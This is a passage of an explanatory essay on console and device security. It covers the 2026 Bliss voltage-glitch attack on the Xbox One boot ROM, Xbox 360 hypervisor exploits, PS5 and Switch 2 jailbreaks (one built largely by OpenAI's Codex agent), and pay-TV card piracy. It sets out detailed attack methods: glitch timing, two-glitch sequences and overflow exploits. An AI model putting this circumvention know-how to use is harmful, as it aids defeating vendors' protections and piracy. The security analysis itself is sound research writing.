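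Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed the result. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures, and suggested that makers of existing products cover the supply lines with resistant epoxy or metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues replied that someone attacking a single device could move the chip to a custom board without these obstacles. For new chips, they recommended circuits that detect voltage drops and code that is harder to disturb. Such code checks each decision twice and represents success and failure by numbers that differ in many bits, so a zeroed register no longer counts as success.

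They had already seen most of these software measures in leaked boot code for Mariko, the revised Tegra X1 in later Switch consoles, but modchips defeated those consoles anyway. Team Xecuter sold the first ones, and by March 2023 clones cost about $70, roughly half the price of a year earlier. *Picofly* (2023), an article on the site Wololo, then announced a modchip that ran on a $3 microcontroller. The modchip's design is open source, according to switch.hacks.guide. *How to hack your Nintendo Switch 2023 edition* (2023) recommended it or a clone for the Switch Lite, the OLED Switch, Mariko consoles and original units with the factory repair. The guide still listed an unrepaired early Switch as the easiest to hack, because it needed no soldering.

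Harrison and colleagues write that random delays and the removal of timing signals make a stable glitch nearly impossible. The last Xbox 360 model supports this claim, but the hardened Mariko code shows that software countermeasures may not be enough. Repeated checks can force an attacker to land more than one glitch in the same start-up, but the 2026 attack on the original Xbox One landed two. An owner can also accept a very low success rate. Bittner and colleagues note that a glitch that works 1% of the time at hundreds of attempts a second is more useful than one that works 10% of the time at three attempts a second. If a countermeasure cut the success rate of GliGli's attack from 25% to 0.1%, the average number of attempts needed would rise from four to 1,000, which would take less than 17 minutes at one attempt a second. A limit on failed starts would help much more, as long as the owner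 cannot rewrite the firmware that enforces it.

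## The Xbox One: a design that held for twelve years

Microsoft built defenses against glitching into its next console, the Xbox One, from the start. According to Microsoft, Tony Chen worked on the design with AMD and Microsoft's hardware team. Chen first described the console's protection publicly in October 2019, using material that 3mdeb noted was already six years old. The console went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke into its boot ROM until March 2026.

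### Secrets in a separate processor

Harrison and colleagues recount that Chen said Microsoft had counted "every exposed pin" as a place to attack. An owner can replace any part outside the main chip with a circuit that imitates it. The chip therefore has to verify whatever comes in through its pins and encrypt any secret that goes out.

The Xbox 360 mostly followed this rule, but its main processor could read the console's secret keys, so anyone who took over that processor could copy them. The Xbox One's main chip contains a second, much smaller processor that handles all the secrets, and no other part of the chip can read them. This security processor has private connections to the main processor and to the circuit that encrypts memory, so its messages never travel over a bus that other components share. It also starts first, as The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked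 After 12 Years* explains in its summary of the 2026 attack. It reads the next programs from flash memory, decrypts them and places them in the main processor's memory, and only then lets the main processor run.

Even the security processor loses access to keys as the start-up proceeds. According to 3mdeb, each key is available only at the stage that needs it, and special registers record a hash of every stage. 3mdeb compares the method to DICE, a scheme in which each program computes a secret for the next one:

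*S*ₙₑₓₜ = HMAC(*S*, *H*(*P*))

Here *S* is the current program's secret, *P* is the next program and *H*(*P*) is its hash. The current program then erases *S*. If an attacker alters *P*, the hash changes, so the altered program gets a different secret and cannot decrypt what the genuine one could. An attacker who takes over the genuine program while it is running gets its secret but cannot recover *S* from it. Thinkst says this benefits Microsoft because exploiting one version of the Xbox One's system software does not let an attacker decrypt or run later versions.

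### Separate machines for games and apps

The Xbox One's hypervisor runs games, system functions and hardware drivers in separate virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share one chip. The security processor supplies a different memory encryption key for each virtual machine, so if one reads what another wrote to memory, it gets only scrambled data.

Microsoft had learned the value of separate encryption keys from a flaw in the early Xbox 360 hypervisor. Harrison and colleagues explain that the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of a 64-bit number but then used all 64. Hackers exploited this through a saved game for *King Kong* to make the hypervisor use unencrypted memory that they controlled. When every virtual machine has its own key, a game cannot prepare memory that the hypervisor would read as valid code.

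In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that gave owners of the Xbox One and its successors full control of the virtual machine in which apps run. But De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reported that it was not a jailbreak and did not allow piracy. Owners could already control the same environment by switching on the console's developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw in an update and removed from its store the app that the exploit used as its entry point, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). The Xbox One's games and start-up chain therefore held for twelve years, but not all of its software did.

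### A boot ROM that expected glitches

Microsoft could repair everything except the boot ROM, so its engineers took particular care with it. In a forum summary of the 2026 talk, the commenter mike_hearn says that a chip or firmware supplier would normally write such code, but Microsoft wrote its own. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the boot ROM at about 64 kilobytes, of which 19 are executable code. That left plenty of room for proper cryptography, unlike the 512 bytes in the original Xbox. The boot ROM checks both an RSA signature and an elliptic-curve signature on the next program. Mike_hearn says the code contains no bugs. Nobody can be certain of that, but the attack that finally succeeded did not exploit one.

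The engineers also removed the features that hackers had used on the Xbox 360. Fuses disable the codes that would show the processor's progress, the debug ports do not work, there is no reset pin to pulse, and owners cannot slow the clock.

Random delays make the timing harder still. The security processor executes roughly 300,000 instructions in the boot ROM, and The CyberSec Guru reports that almost half of them belong to 37 delays of unpredictable length.

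Other measures were meant to limit the damage if a glitch succeeded. At 13 checkpoints, the boot ROM updates a running hash of its completed steps, and it resets the system if a step is missing or out of order. Extra bits stored with each instruction reveal whether the processor has misread it. The boot ROM also divides its work into compartments, using a circuit called the memory protection unit to enforce 12 regions of memory. Code that reads from flash, for example, can use only its assigned region, so an attacker who took over that code still could not reach the rest of the security processor.

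### What Microsoft chose not to defend against

Chen aimed to make attacking a console cost more than buying ten games. Microsoft therefore did not plan for attacks inside the chip, which require tools costing thousands of dollars. 3mdeb's summary calls modifying a chip with 28-nanometer features uneconomic.

But someone who only wants to read the boot ROM can destroy a single chip and share the result. According to mike_hearn, someone did this because the code had never leaked. They photographed the boot ROM under a scanning electron microscope and converted the pictures into bits. He adds that the code barely helped, since it had no bugs to exploit. It would still have been valuable to anyone planning a glitch, because it shows which instructions are worth disturbing.

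In October 2024, nearly eleven years after the launch, Harrison and colleagues could still title their section on the console "There weren't any Xbox One modchips". They credited the absence of modchips to strong architecture and careful implementation. The researcher who would later break the boot ROM had already been working on it for months.

### Finding the right moment

Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, which he called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. He is a professional security researcher rather than a typical console hobbyist. His firm, RET2, took part in the hacking contest Pwn2Own in October 2024, where its targets included a Sonos smart speaker. But according to The CyberSec Guru, he had never glitched a chip before he started on the Xbox One in early 2024.

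At first he could not tell what the security processor was doing or which power line supplied it. He measured the current on the main chip's supply lines, since a processor draws slightly different amounts of power for different operations. The line that supplies the chip's northbridge showed patterns that looked like the start-up code running. After he removed capacitors from the board and fed the line from a cleaner supply, the patterns were clear enough to show the random delays.

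Gaasedelen's first successful glitch restored the progress codes. About 2,000 instructions after a reset, the boot ROM sets up some of the chip's general-purpose pins and reads the fuse that decides whether to send the codes. *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, by the hobbyist Torus, explains how an attacker can recognize this moment. Each pin floats and picks up a little electrical noise until the boot ROM sets it up, and then it sits at exactly zero volts. At about that point, Gaasedelen used a transistor to connect the northbridge supply to ground for 100 to 200 nanoseconds. After hundreds of automatic restarts, the processor sent the codes despite the fuse, and they appeared on unmarked contacts on the motherboard.

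This glitch is not part of the finished attack, but it showed that the security processor could be disturbed and gave Gaasedelen a map of the start-up. He also found better timing signals. Before the boot ROM's main work begins, the processor reads three groups of fuses, and each reading causes a dip of about 50 millivolts that he amplified into a clean pulse. The signals he had used before could vary by as much as a millisecond from one start to the next. Measured from the fuse readings, his target came 268 microseconds later and varied by only 175 nanoseconds. That narrowed the uncertainty by a factor of

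1,000,000 / 175 ≈ 5,700.

The random delays lose most of their value once an attacker has such a signal. They make the time between power-on and a given instruction unpredictable, but an attacker can start counting from any later event visible outside the chip. A boot ROM cannot hide all of these events, because it must read fuses and fetch the next program from flash. Harrison and colleagues had advised designers to watch for outputs that give an attacker a stable timing reference. Microsoft had removed the outputs meant for engineers, but the processor's normal operation still produced others.

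### Two glitches in one start-up

The boot ROM copies the next program's header from flash into the security processor's memory before checking any signature on it. An owner can write anything into that header. The copying routine moves data through the processor's registers, the few storage locations it uses for calculations. The routine saves the registers' contents first and restores them at the end.

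Gaasedelen filled the header with a recognizable pattern and aimed a glitch at the instruction that restores the registers. When that instruction failed, the registers still held his data, and the processor took the address of its next instruction from them. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the processor jumped to addresses beginning with 5858 in hexadecimal, which came from the pattern. Error codes on another connection confirmed that he could control where the processor jumped.

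On many devices this would have completed the attack, but the Xbox One's memory protection unit confined his code to the compartment for reading flash. He therefore needed another glitch earlier in the same start-up, while the boot ROM was still setting up the 12 regions. The boot ROM does this in a loop and then switches the unit on. A voltage drop during the loop made the processor leave it early and skip the instruction that switches on the unit.

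With both glitches, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker's equipment waits for the fuse readings, counts 268 microseconds and briefly collapses the supply voltage. The memory protection unit stays off.
2. The boot ROM begins to copy the attacker's header from flash.
3. A second voltage drop disrupts the end of the copy, and the processor jumps into the header, which contains a small program.
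4. This program still runs with low privileges. But no compartment confines it now, so it overwrites the saved registers of the boot ROM's privileged mode. When the processor returns to that mode, it follows the attacker's values.

From then on, the attacker controls the security processor completely. The boot ROM has not yet derived the keys for later stages or checked either signature, so the attacker can skip both checks.

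The other safeguards did not prevent this. The extra bits stored with each instruction can show that the processor read the right instruction, but they cannot ensure that it executes it correctly while its voltage is collapsing. The checkpoints can detect a missing step only if the processor reaches the next checkpoint and performs the check, and an attacker may have taken over by then.

### The odds

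Semiconductor Engineering gives each glitch a success rate of about 1%, even with well-chosen timing. If the two are independent, the chance that both land in the same start-up is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. An attacker would need 10,000 tries on average. The chance of failing *N* times in a row is 0.9999*ᴺ*, which is 37% after 10,000 tries and 5% after 30,000.

These odds are much worse than the one in four that GliGli achieved on the Xbox 360, but a machine makes the attempts. Each attempt can end as soon as the boot ROM has copied the header, very early in the start-up. At ten attempts a second, 10,000 would take about 17 minutes. The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen's setup took one to 30 minutes to succeed, and that he expected better tuning to reduce this to seconds.

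Finding the right settings took far longer. Switching off memory protection changed the timing of the copy, so Gaasedelen had to search for the second glitch again, this time with the first one in place. Since the first works only once in 100 tries, 99% of the tries in this search could reveal nothing about the second. Suppose that an attacker wants to compare 100 possible timings, and that even the right one works 1% of the time. Testing each timing 100 times under the proper conditions takes

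100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000

restarts. Gaasedelen's search did run to millions of them, and the constant rewriting wore out several flash chips, which he replaced with an industrial type. Anyone who repeats the attack can begin with his settings, though they may need adjusting for a different console or circuit.

Gaasedelen succeeded with such unreliable glitches because the console didn't limit his attempts. A third necessary glitch with the same 1% success rate would have raised the average number of attempts to a million, or about 28 hours at ten a second. A limit on failed starts would have stopped the search much sooner, but it might also have disabled consoles with faulty power supplies.

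### What the attack opens

Gaasedelen showed that he could copy the contents of the fuses and decrypt every later start-up program, including firmware for a processor that handles encrypted game data. An attacker who controls the security processor can use its decryption circuits to decrypt a file even without seeing the key. The attacker can also alter any later program before it starts, including the hypervisor, and no version of the system software is safe from this. Microsoft's arrangement of disappearing keys protects earlier stages from later ones, so it doesn't help against an attack on the boot ROM, which is the first stage.

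TechSpot wrote that the exploit could make private keys accessible. These can only be keys stored in the console, not the ones Microsoft signs with. Each owner therefore has to modify their own console, which then has to repeat the glitches every time it starts.

Microsoft cannot repair the consoles it has sold, but it can still try to keep hacked ones off its online service. Mike_hearn expects that a hacked console could disguise its software from Microsoft's servers, but that its owner would have to respond to each new check and could not hide that it is a 2013 model.

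Gaasedelen said he wanted to help with repair and preservation, not piracy. Each Xbox One disc drive works only with its original motherboard, and a console with corrupted flash memory has so far been impossible to repair. With control of the boot ROM, a repairer could fit another drive or replace the flash chip. Archivists could study and preserve software that depends on Microsoft's servers. The same access would let a developer remove the checks that block copied games, though someone would still have to write the software to do it.

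### Which consoles are affected

Bliss works only on the original 2013 hardware, not on the later Xbox One S or One X, according to Pure Xbox. It requires few parts (a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and three or four wires), but an owner must also remove several small capacitors from under the board and make the voltage drop very sharply on a supply line designed to hold steady. Pure Xbox warns that few owners would want to attempt so many modifications.

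Torus, a hobbyist, began trying to reproduce the attack when the recording of the talk appeared in March. Using inexpensive parts and leaked drawings of the circuit board, Torus eventually reproduced the first of Gaasedelen's three glitches, which restores the progress codes. Much of the work was getting the voltage to drop far enough without restarting the whole console. Someone could package the finished method as a modchip, as happened with the reset glitch, and spare later users most of this work.

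Microsoft seems to have recognized the weakness early. The CyberSec Guru reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had enabled monitors inside the chip that detect sudden voltage drops. If so, consoles made after that date may resist Bliss even if they look the same as the first ones. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists glitch protection among the features of the Xbox One X. Newer models also use separate processors for reset and security. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that reads the monitors, but he has no plans to try.

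Other designers run the same instructions on two processor cores and have the chip stop if the results differ. In the discussion of mike_hearn's summary, one commenter said that Nintendo's Switch 2 does this in two of its processors, one of which is similar to the Xbox One's security processor. Another suggested running the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that one voltage drop would disturb a different instruction in each. An attacker would then have to cause matching errors at two separate moments.

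### A commercial success and a technical defeat

Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating system security, called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", as quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"*. The design met Microsoft's needs well enough to justify the praise. While the Xbox One was Microsoft's main console, nobody published a way to play copied games on it. Its successors, the Xbox Series X and S, went on sale in November 2020, and Bliss appeared more than five years after that. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News called protection for a whole console generation "an unqualified triumph" and argued that even one year would have been a success.

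One researcher with no earlier experience of glitching defeated the boot ROM in about two years, although Microsoft had designed it specifically to withstand glitching. He used AI tools to help build software imitations of the boot ROM and the hardware around it. The twelve years that the design held therefore don't measure how much work the attack required, particularly since few people had a strong reason to attempt it.

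Gaasedelen's attack, Bliss, was of a kind that Microsoft had set out to defend against. Somebody had opened a chip to read the boot ROM, but Bliss itself works from the circuit board, through the power supply, and leaves the chip intact. Its parts cost a small fraction of Microsoft's $600 target, and the 2013 consoles held out because developing the attack took years of skilled work.

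## Flaws in the running software, and AI help in finding them

Gaasedelen's attack gives control of the Xbox One from the first stage of its start-up. An owner who only wants to run unsigned code can often do so more easily by letting the console start normally and then attacking the approved software while it runs, as Wii owners did with a saved game. The vendor's signature on a program does not cover the saved games, discs, web pages and USB messages that the program reads later.

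The access an owner gains depends on which program contains the flaw. Games and apps run with few privileges, in what programmers call userland. Below them is the kernel, the core of the operating system, and many consoles also have a hypervisor below the kernel. An attacker usually starts in userland and needs another flaw to reach each lower level. News reports call the result a jailbreak, whichever level the attacker reached.

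### A hypervisor that checked half a number

The Xbox 360's signed and encrypted hypervisor was well protected from direct tampering, and other software could use it only through system calls. To make a system call, a program puts the number of the service it needs into a 64-bit register and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor then looks up the number in a table that lists where each service's code begins.

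Before the lookup, the hypervisor has to make sure that the number is not beyond the end of the table. Harrison and colleagues explain that it checked only the lower 32 bits of the number and then used all 64. Suppose a program asks for service number

2³² + 70 = 4,294,967,366.

The lower 32 bits of this number are 70, which is a valid service number, so the check succeeds. If each table entry takes four bytes, the hypervisor should read the entry 280 bytes into the table, but it reads from more than 17 billion bytes past that point.

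The Xbox 360 has only 512 megabytes of memory and doesn't need such large addresses to locate data, but its processor uses the upper bits of an address to determine whether to treat the memory as encrypted. By choosing the upper half of the number, hackers could make the hypervisor read the entry from unencrypted memory, where they had already written their own value. The hypervisor then jumped to the address that value specified.

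Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* describes how hackers first reached the flaw through the game *King Kong*. The console did not check a signature on the game's shaders, which are small programs for the graphics chip. Shaders can write their results to main memory, so the hackers altered one to overwrite the place where the kernel keeps a paused task's registers. When the kernel resumed that task, it loaded the hackers' values and made a system call with the oversized number.

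Owners wanted to return to versions 4532 and 4548 because those versions had this flaw. Microsoft introduced it in 4532, and the version on the first consoles did not have it.

### A new way to deliver an old flaw

In 2009 hackers announced a modification that started unsigned code in less than five seconds and needed neither *King Kong* nor a shader. An owner had to bridge three points on the motherboard and rewrite the flash memory. Owners called it the JTAG hack, after the standard test port it used on the graphics chip. It exploited the same hypervisor error as the *King Kong* hack, not a new hardware flaw, and Free60 says the result was the same.

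To trigger the error, an attacker needs prepared values in two separate blocks of memory. The console's flash controller can fill both with a single copy, because when it copies a page of flash directly into main memory, it sends the page's 512 bytes of data to one address and its 16 bytes of error-correction data to another. The system management controller, running firmware that the hackers had altered, could start such a copy but could not set its destination. The graphics chip's test port could set the destination, but the start-up code switched the port off long before the kernel ran. The hackers therefore set the destination through the port early in the start-up, and the management controller started the copy later, when the kernel requested the time of day.

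The hackers also had to make an updated console start the flawed version. They used a mode left over from the factory, in which the loader skips the data that ties software to one console and ignores a checksum that would have revealed the altered controller firmware. This mode originally ignored all updates and started the launch version, which was no use to them. A later loader applied updates in factory mode too, so the hackers could start version 4532 no matter how many update fuses the console had burned.

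Consoles with Microsoft's fix for the timing attack had a loader that the hackers could not decrypt. But they had the previous version of the loader, and they could see what Microsoft had changed in the program that runs before the loader. They made the corresponding changes to the old loader by hand, and the result matched the hash that the console checked for.

The game and the soldered wires both only put data into memory, and that data was harmless unless the hypervisor misread it. Fixing the hypervisor was therefore the right repair for both methods, but it was not enough while hackers could still start an old version. Microsoft's summer 2009 update stopped them from doing so. Neither method worked on updated consoles, and hackers had no general way into them until the reset glitch of 2011. Owners who had not installed the update could still use either method.

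### Sony's updates in 2026

The same contest has moved much faster on the PlayStation 5. In March 2026 Andy Nguyen, a Google security engineer known to console hackers as TheFlow, showed the console running Linux and *Grand Theft Auto 5*. His project used hypervisor flaws that Sony had already fixed. *The Famed PS5 Linux Project Lead Quits Over a Premature Exploit Report* (Rudra, 2026) reports that it supported only system versions 3.00 to 7.61, which few owners would still have had unless they had avoided updates for years.

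At the end of September, hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak that worked on far more consoles. It worked on firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60 on both the PlayStation 5 and the PlayStation 5 Pro, according to Connor's *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (2026). TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that it took less than a minute and let owners run homebrew and copied games, including *Marvel's Wolverine*, which had gone on sale two weeks before. Relapse did not work on version 14.00, which Sony had released in mid-September.

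Relapse apparently did not reach the hypervisor. Two weeks later, *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif avec un exploit* (Matteo, 2026) reported that all earlier hypervisor breaks had affected only very old versions. The article covered Byepervisor Reborn, an exploit for version 13.60 and below that uses a weakness as the console wakes from rest mode. The exploit lets an attacker read and change the hypervisor's memory, which should make it possible to run Linux on much newer consoles.

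Sony fixed this weakness in version 14.10, so 14.00 must still have contained it. The exploit probably works only up to version 13.60 because an attacker has to control the kernel first, and Relapse provides no way to do that on 14.00.

Sony released PS5 firmware 14.10 around the start of October. On October 20, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported a video of an apparent kernel exploit for it. The Russian site SecurityLab calculated that the version had lasted less than three weeks, but added that hackers could not yet extract protected game files on it. Sony released 14.20 on October 21. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) reported that within hours a hacker showed code running on the new version in userland, without control of the kernel.

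GamesRadar+'s *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak* covers events up to December 3. A hacker said in late November that a jailbreak for version 14.23 was finished, and Sony then released 14.40 with unspecified "security fixes".

| System version | Release | Public attacks by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.00 to 13.60 | before mid-September | homebrew and copied games through Relapse; control of the hypervisor through Byepervisor Reborn |
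| 14.00 | mid-September | Relapse does not work; hypervisor weakness still present |
| 14.10 | around the start of October | apparent kernel exploit, shown on video |
| 14.20 | October 21 | code in userland |
| 14.23 | by late November | a jailbreak announced but not released |
| 14.40 | early December | none reported at release |

The entries from 14.10 onward rest mostly on videos and announcements, which are weaker evidence than a tool that anyone can download. All of these attacks target replaceable software, so Sony can fix the flaws with updates, which it cannot do for the boot ROM keys that leaked in December 2025.

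### Why an update protects only the consoles that install it

Like owners of the first Switch, PlayStation 5 owners who want to run homebrew or copied games have reason to refuse an update. When Sony released version 14.40, one account that follows jailbreaks told its readers to stay on the lowest version possible. The advice makes sense because owners generally cannot return to an earlier version after updating.

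Consoles in warehouses and shops don't update themselves. TechSpot noted that most PlayStation 5 models on sale at the end of September still had a software version vulnerable to Relapse. Anyone could therefore buy a new, vulnerable console after Sony had released a version that resisted the attack.

Sony can pressure owners to install updates by restricting access to new games. Zwiezen (2026) explains in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* that *Grand Theft Auto 6* is available only as a download, and that the PlayStation store works only on consoles with the newest system software. An owner who wanted to buy the game legally had to update and give up the jailbreak. A pirated copy might run on an older version, but someone first had to extract the game from a console that could play it. GamesRadar+ reported that Sony required an update for the game, which could slow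 hackers for this reason.

An update can protect new games even if millions of older consoles stay open. The protection is incomplete, as *Marvel's Wolverine* showed, and it depends on owners wanting something the vendor still controls. Sony could not use new games to pressure someone into updating if they wanted the console only as a cheap Linux computer.

Harper also describes Overdrive, which imitated Sony's store but offered full games for free. It disappeared within a day of a legal demand, although he expected similar services to follow. A company can take legal action against a website even when the company's engineers can no longer reach the consoles that use it.

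### What Codex did on the Switch 2

In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid published the first known jailbreak of Nintendo's Switch 2, which he made with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. His account, *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026), distinguishes fairly clearly between Codex's work and his own.

He began by connecting a Switch 2 and an original Switch to equipment that let Codex operate them without him. For each console, one device sent controller inputs over USB and returned the picture from the screen. When the Switch 2 crashed, somebody had to press its power button, so he mounted a motorized light-switch flicker from Amazon above the button. He says he was joking when he captioned a picture in his post with an instruction to Codex to jailbreak the console and "make no mistakes", though many readers took it for the real instruction. He set Codex the goal of running code in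 userland, which it did not achieve on its own. He estimates that the work took about two weeks of substantial effort.

Codex first attacked the web browser through a known flaw in WebKit, the software that displays web pages, and managed to redirect the program's execution. But Nintendo had enabled several defenses. Programs could execute the browser's code but not read it, so an attacker could not search it for useful fragments. The processor also required a cryptographic mark on the addresses it jumped to, and the browser checked that each jump led to a suitable kind of function. Codex could substitute one existing function for another but got no further. Hajhamid left it running on the browser as a "side bet" and looked for an easier target.

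His idea was to attack games made for the original Switch, which the Switch 2 can also run. Game studios compile these games without the newest defenses because the older processor does not support the cryptographic marks. Hackers had also broken the older console's root of trust, so he could decrypt the games and read their code. The flaw in Nvidia's boot ROM therefore helped an attacker against the Switch 2, even though it has a different chip.

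He chose SmileBASIC 4, a tool for writing small programs, because hackers had used an earlier edition to break into the Nintendo 3DS. Codex found an error in the way it removes items from a list. The program adds the position of the first item to the number of items and checks that the sum does not exceed the length of the list. It stores the sum in 32 bits, with a highest possible value of 2,147,483,647, and anything higher wraps around to a negative number. For example,

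1,500,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 = 2,500,000,000

becomes

2,500,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,794,967,296.

A negative sum is less than the length of any list, so the check succeeds and the program moves memory it shouldn't. Codex used this to read and write far outside the list, and then to run code. It could develop the attack on the original Switch while another copy of Codex continued working on the Switch 2's browser. SmileBASIC's check failed because of how many bits a number occupied, as did a check in the Xbox 360's hypervisor nineteen years earlier.

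Code inside a game can do little more than the game itself, so the next target was one of the system services, which run as separate programs with more privileges. Hajhamid gave several copies of Codex this goal. Most chose the audio and local wireless services, where people had found errors before, and some looked at the graphics driver. Hajhamid chose the service that manages files because it was large and probably resembled the version on the original Switch, and because he expected it could provide decrypted copies of other services. This service copied certain file paths into a block of memory without checking that they would fit, much as the Tegra X1's boot ROM had done with USB replies.

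The finished jailbreak can run code with the privileges of any ordinary system service and of the file service. It lets an owner run homebrew, study and modify Switch 2 games, back up saved games and use most of the console's hardware. Codex then produced a modified *Mario Kart World* with new characters in one day, and Hajhamid says it did so entirely by itself.

The jailbreak left much of the console locked. He does not claim to have broken the boot ROM or obtained any signing keys. The jailbreak disappears when the console restarts, and Gaming Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026) noted that it offered no modified system software and that saved games were still encrypted when extracted.

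Nintendo could also respond quickly. Within a day or so it had apparently removed SmileBASIC 4 from its online shop. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) pointed out that this was a problem for anyone who had not already bought it. On November 10, less than three weeks after the release, Nintendo issued version 23.5.0. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) quoted the hacker OatmealDome as saying that this version fixed the error in the operating system. SmileBASIC and another game still had exploitable errors, but code that took over either game could no longer get out of it.

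According to Hajhamid's account, Codex found a new, exploitable error in a large program and built a working attack on it, which would normally take a skilled person. It failed against the software Nintendo had hardened most, and the project succeeded because Hajhamid decided to attack old games instead of the browser. Gaasedelen had also used AI in a supporting role, to build imitations of the Xbox One's boot ROM. But Hajhamid's equipment was cheap, and several copies of Codex could search different services at the same time while he worked on another. One person could therefore do work that had once needed a group like fail0verflow.

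### A flaw that three people found

On September 15, 2026, five weeks before the Switch 2 jailbreak, Nguyen announced that he was giving up work on the PlayStation 5. He had planned to finish Linux for the PlayStation 5 Pro and release it in 2027, using a hypervisor flaw he had found earlier and kept secret. Another hacker, Jordy, had now reported the same flaw to Sony through HackerOne, a site where companies pay for such reports.

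Nguyen wanted to keep the flaw secret until the release of *Grand Theft Auto 6*, due on November 19, so that owners could update, buy the game and still install Linux. He had asked Jordy to wait at least until then, and Jordy had agreed.

Jordy said he had found the flaw without help from anyone else, using what he called his "trusty ai clanker machine". A few hours after the agreement, according to Rudra, a third person found it, also with AI. Jordy concluded that more people would find it and that one of them would soon claim the reward, so he reported it first. Sony paid him $50,000, as GAMINGbible's *PlayStation user nets $50,000 after reporting PS5 exploit in lesser-known rewards scheme* (2026) reported in October. 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026), a Chinese summary of an IGN article, adds that family difficulties made a guaranteed payment attractive to him. It lists the affected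 versions as 13.60 to 14.00, so Sony must have fixed the flaw in 14.10, about two weeks after the report. Byepervisor Reborn exploits a hypervisor weakness that also ended with 14.10. This may be the same flaw, but neither Matteo nor 3DM connects the two.

Jordy credits the model with the discovery, but his statements do not show how much he guided it. Sony's payment is good evidence that the flaw was real. Nguyen complained that the scene had become "a bunch of noobs using LLMs and writing hacks they don't even understand". That may fairly describe some newcomers, but a report affects Sony the same way whether or not its sender understands the flaw.

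Independent discovery is not new. At least five people or groups had found the boot ROM flaw in the first Switch within a few months, and their embargo collapsed as well. The difference is how quickly it can now happen, and how much less skill it takes. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at random times, at an average rate *λ*. The chance that nobody else finds it during a wait of length *t* is

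*P* = e^(−*λt*).

Nguyen needed the secret to last for 65 days, from September 15 to November 19. If someone rediscovers such a flaw once every two years on average, *λt* is 65/730, or about 0.09, and the secret has a 91% chance of lasting. If someone rediscovers it once a month, *λt* is about 2.2 and the chance falls to 11%. These rates are illustrative, since two discoveries close together do not establish an average. But someone who could once keep such a flaw secret for a year or more may now find it worth keeping for only a few weeks.

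A flaw also stays secret only if everyone who finds it keeps quiet. If three people know about a flaw and each has a 90% chance of saying nothing, the chance that it stays secret is 0.9³, or 73%. The reward makes silence less likely, because a company normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. Someone who believes others are close to finding it gains nothing by waiting and may lose $50,000. Jordy kept to the agreement while he thought only he and Nguyen knew, and broke it once a third person appeared. Sony can also run similar models on its own source code, which the hackers do not have, and fix a flaw before anyone uses it.

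This applies most strongly to software that many people can read and test. Codex made the least progress on Switch 2 programs whose code was unavailable, and a model cannot search a boot ROM that nobody has extracted. Someone who has spent months extracting such code can still expect to keep a discovery to themselves longer than someone who finds an error in a web browser. Hajhamid is keeping secret one of his findings from an attempt to attack Switch games that contain a browser.

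The hacker with the jailbreak for version 14.23 planned for the possibility that someone else would find the same flaw. They would withhold the exploit until Sony fixed the flaw, but release it by January 1 even if Sony had not. If someone else reports the flaw and Sony fixes it, the hacker can publish at once, and owners who stayed on 14.23 can still use the exploit. The plan works only for consoles that do not update, so the hacker told owners in advance which version to keep.

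## Pay-TV cards and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A PlayStation 5 owner can refuse Sony's updates for years and still play the games already on the console. Someone who watches satellite television with a hacked card cannot refuse the broadcaster's commands as easily, because they arrive in the same signal as the programs. In January 2001, the American company DirecTV used that signal to destroy hacked cards in viewers' homes. Twenty years later, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards that had no such link to their maker. Both cases resemble proposed controls on AI chips more closely than consoles do, because DirecTV had to keep renewing permission for equipment in strangers' hands and Nvidia wanted to restrict one use of a processor without affecting the others.

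### What the card does

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone below it, so the broadcaster scrambles the picture and lets only subscribers unscramble it. In a typical system, the receiver needs a 64-bit key called a control word, which the broadcaster changes every few seconds and sends encrypted alongside the picture. The receiver passes the encrypted control word to a smart card, a small computer embedded in plastic the size of a credit card. If the viewer has paid for the channel, the card decrypts the control word and returns it.

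All subscribers receive the same picture, so every card has to produce the same control word at the same moment. This lets pirates share one paid card among many receivers over a network. The control word is a 64-bit key that changes every ten seconds, so sending it takes only 6.4 bits a second, compared with several million for the picture.

DirecTV's pirates mostly changed the software on the cards so that the cards approved every channel. Someone first had to extract the secrets from a card's chip, which took skill and equipment. *Attacks on Pay-TV*, a set of slides from the University of Cambridge, warned that pirates would reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected to make a million dollars from it. Other people could then repeat the modification cheaply. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes how this spread with the H card, which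 came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. Canadian dealers sold devices for reprogramming it, and the software was easy to find online. DirecTV had no license to operate in Canada, where selling hacked cards was not a crime.

In the United States a hacked card cost about $325 to $425 on the black market, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Customs agents sold 3,577 of them in an undercover operation that ended in June 1999. The next month, DirecTV disabled all of those cards by satellite.

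### A program in 63 pieces

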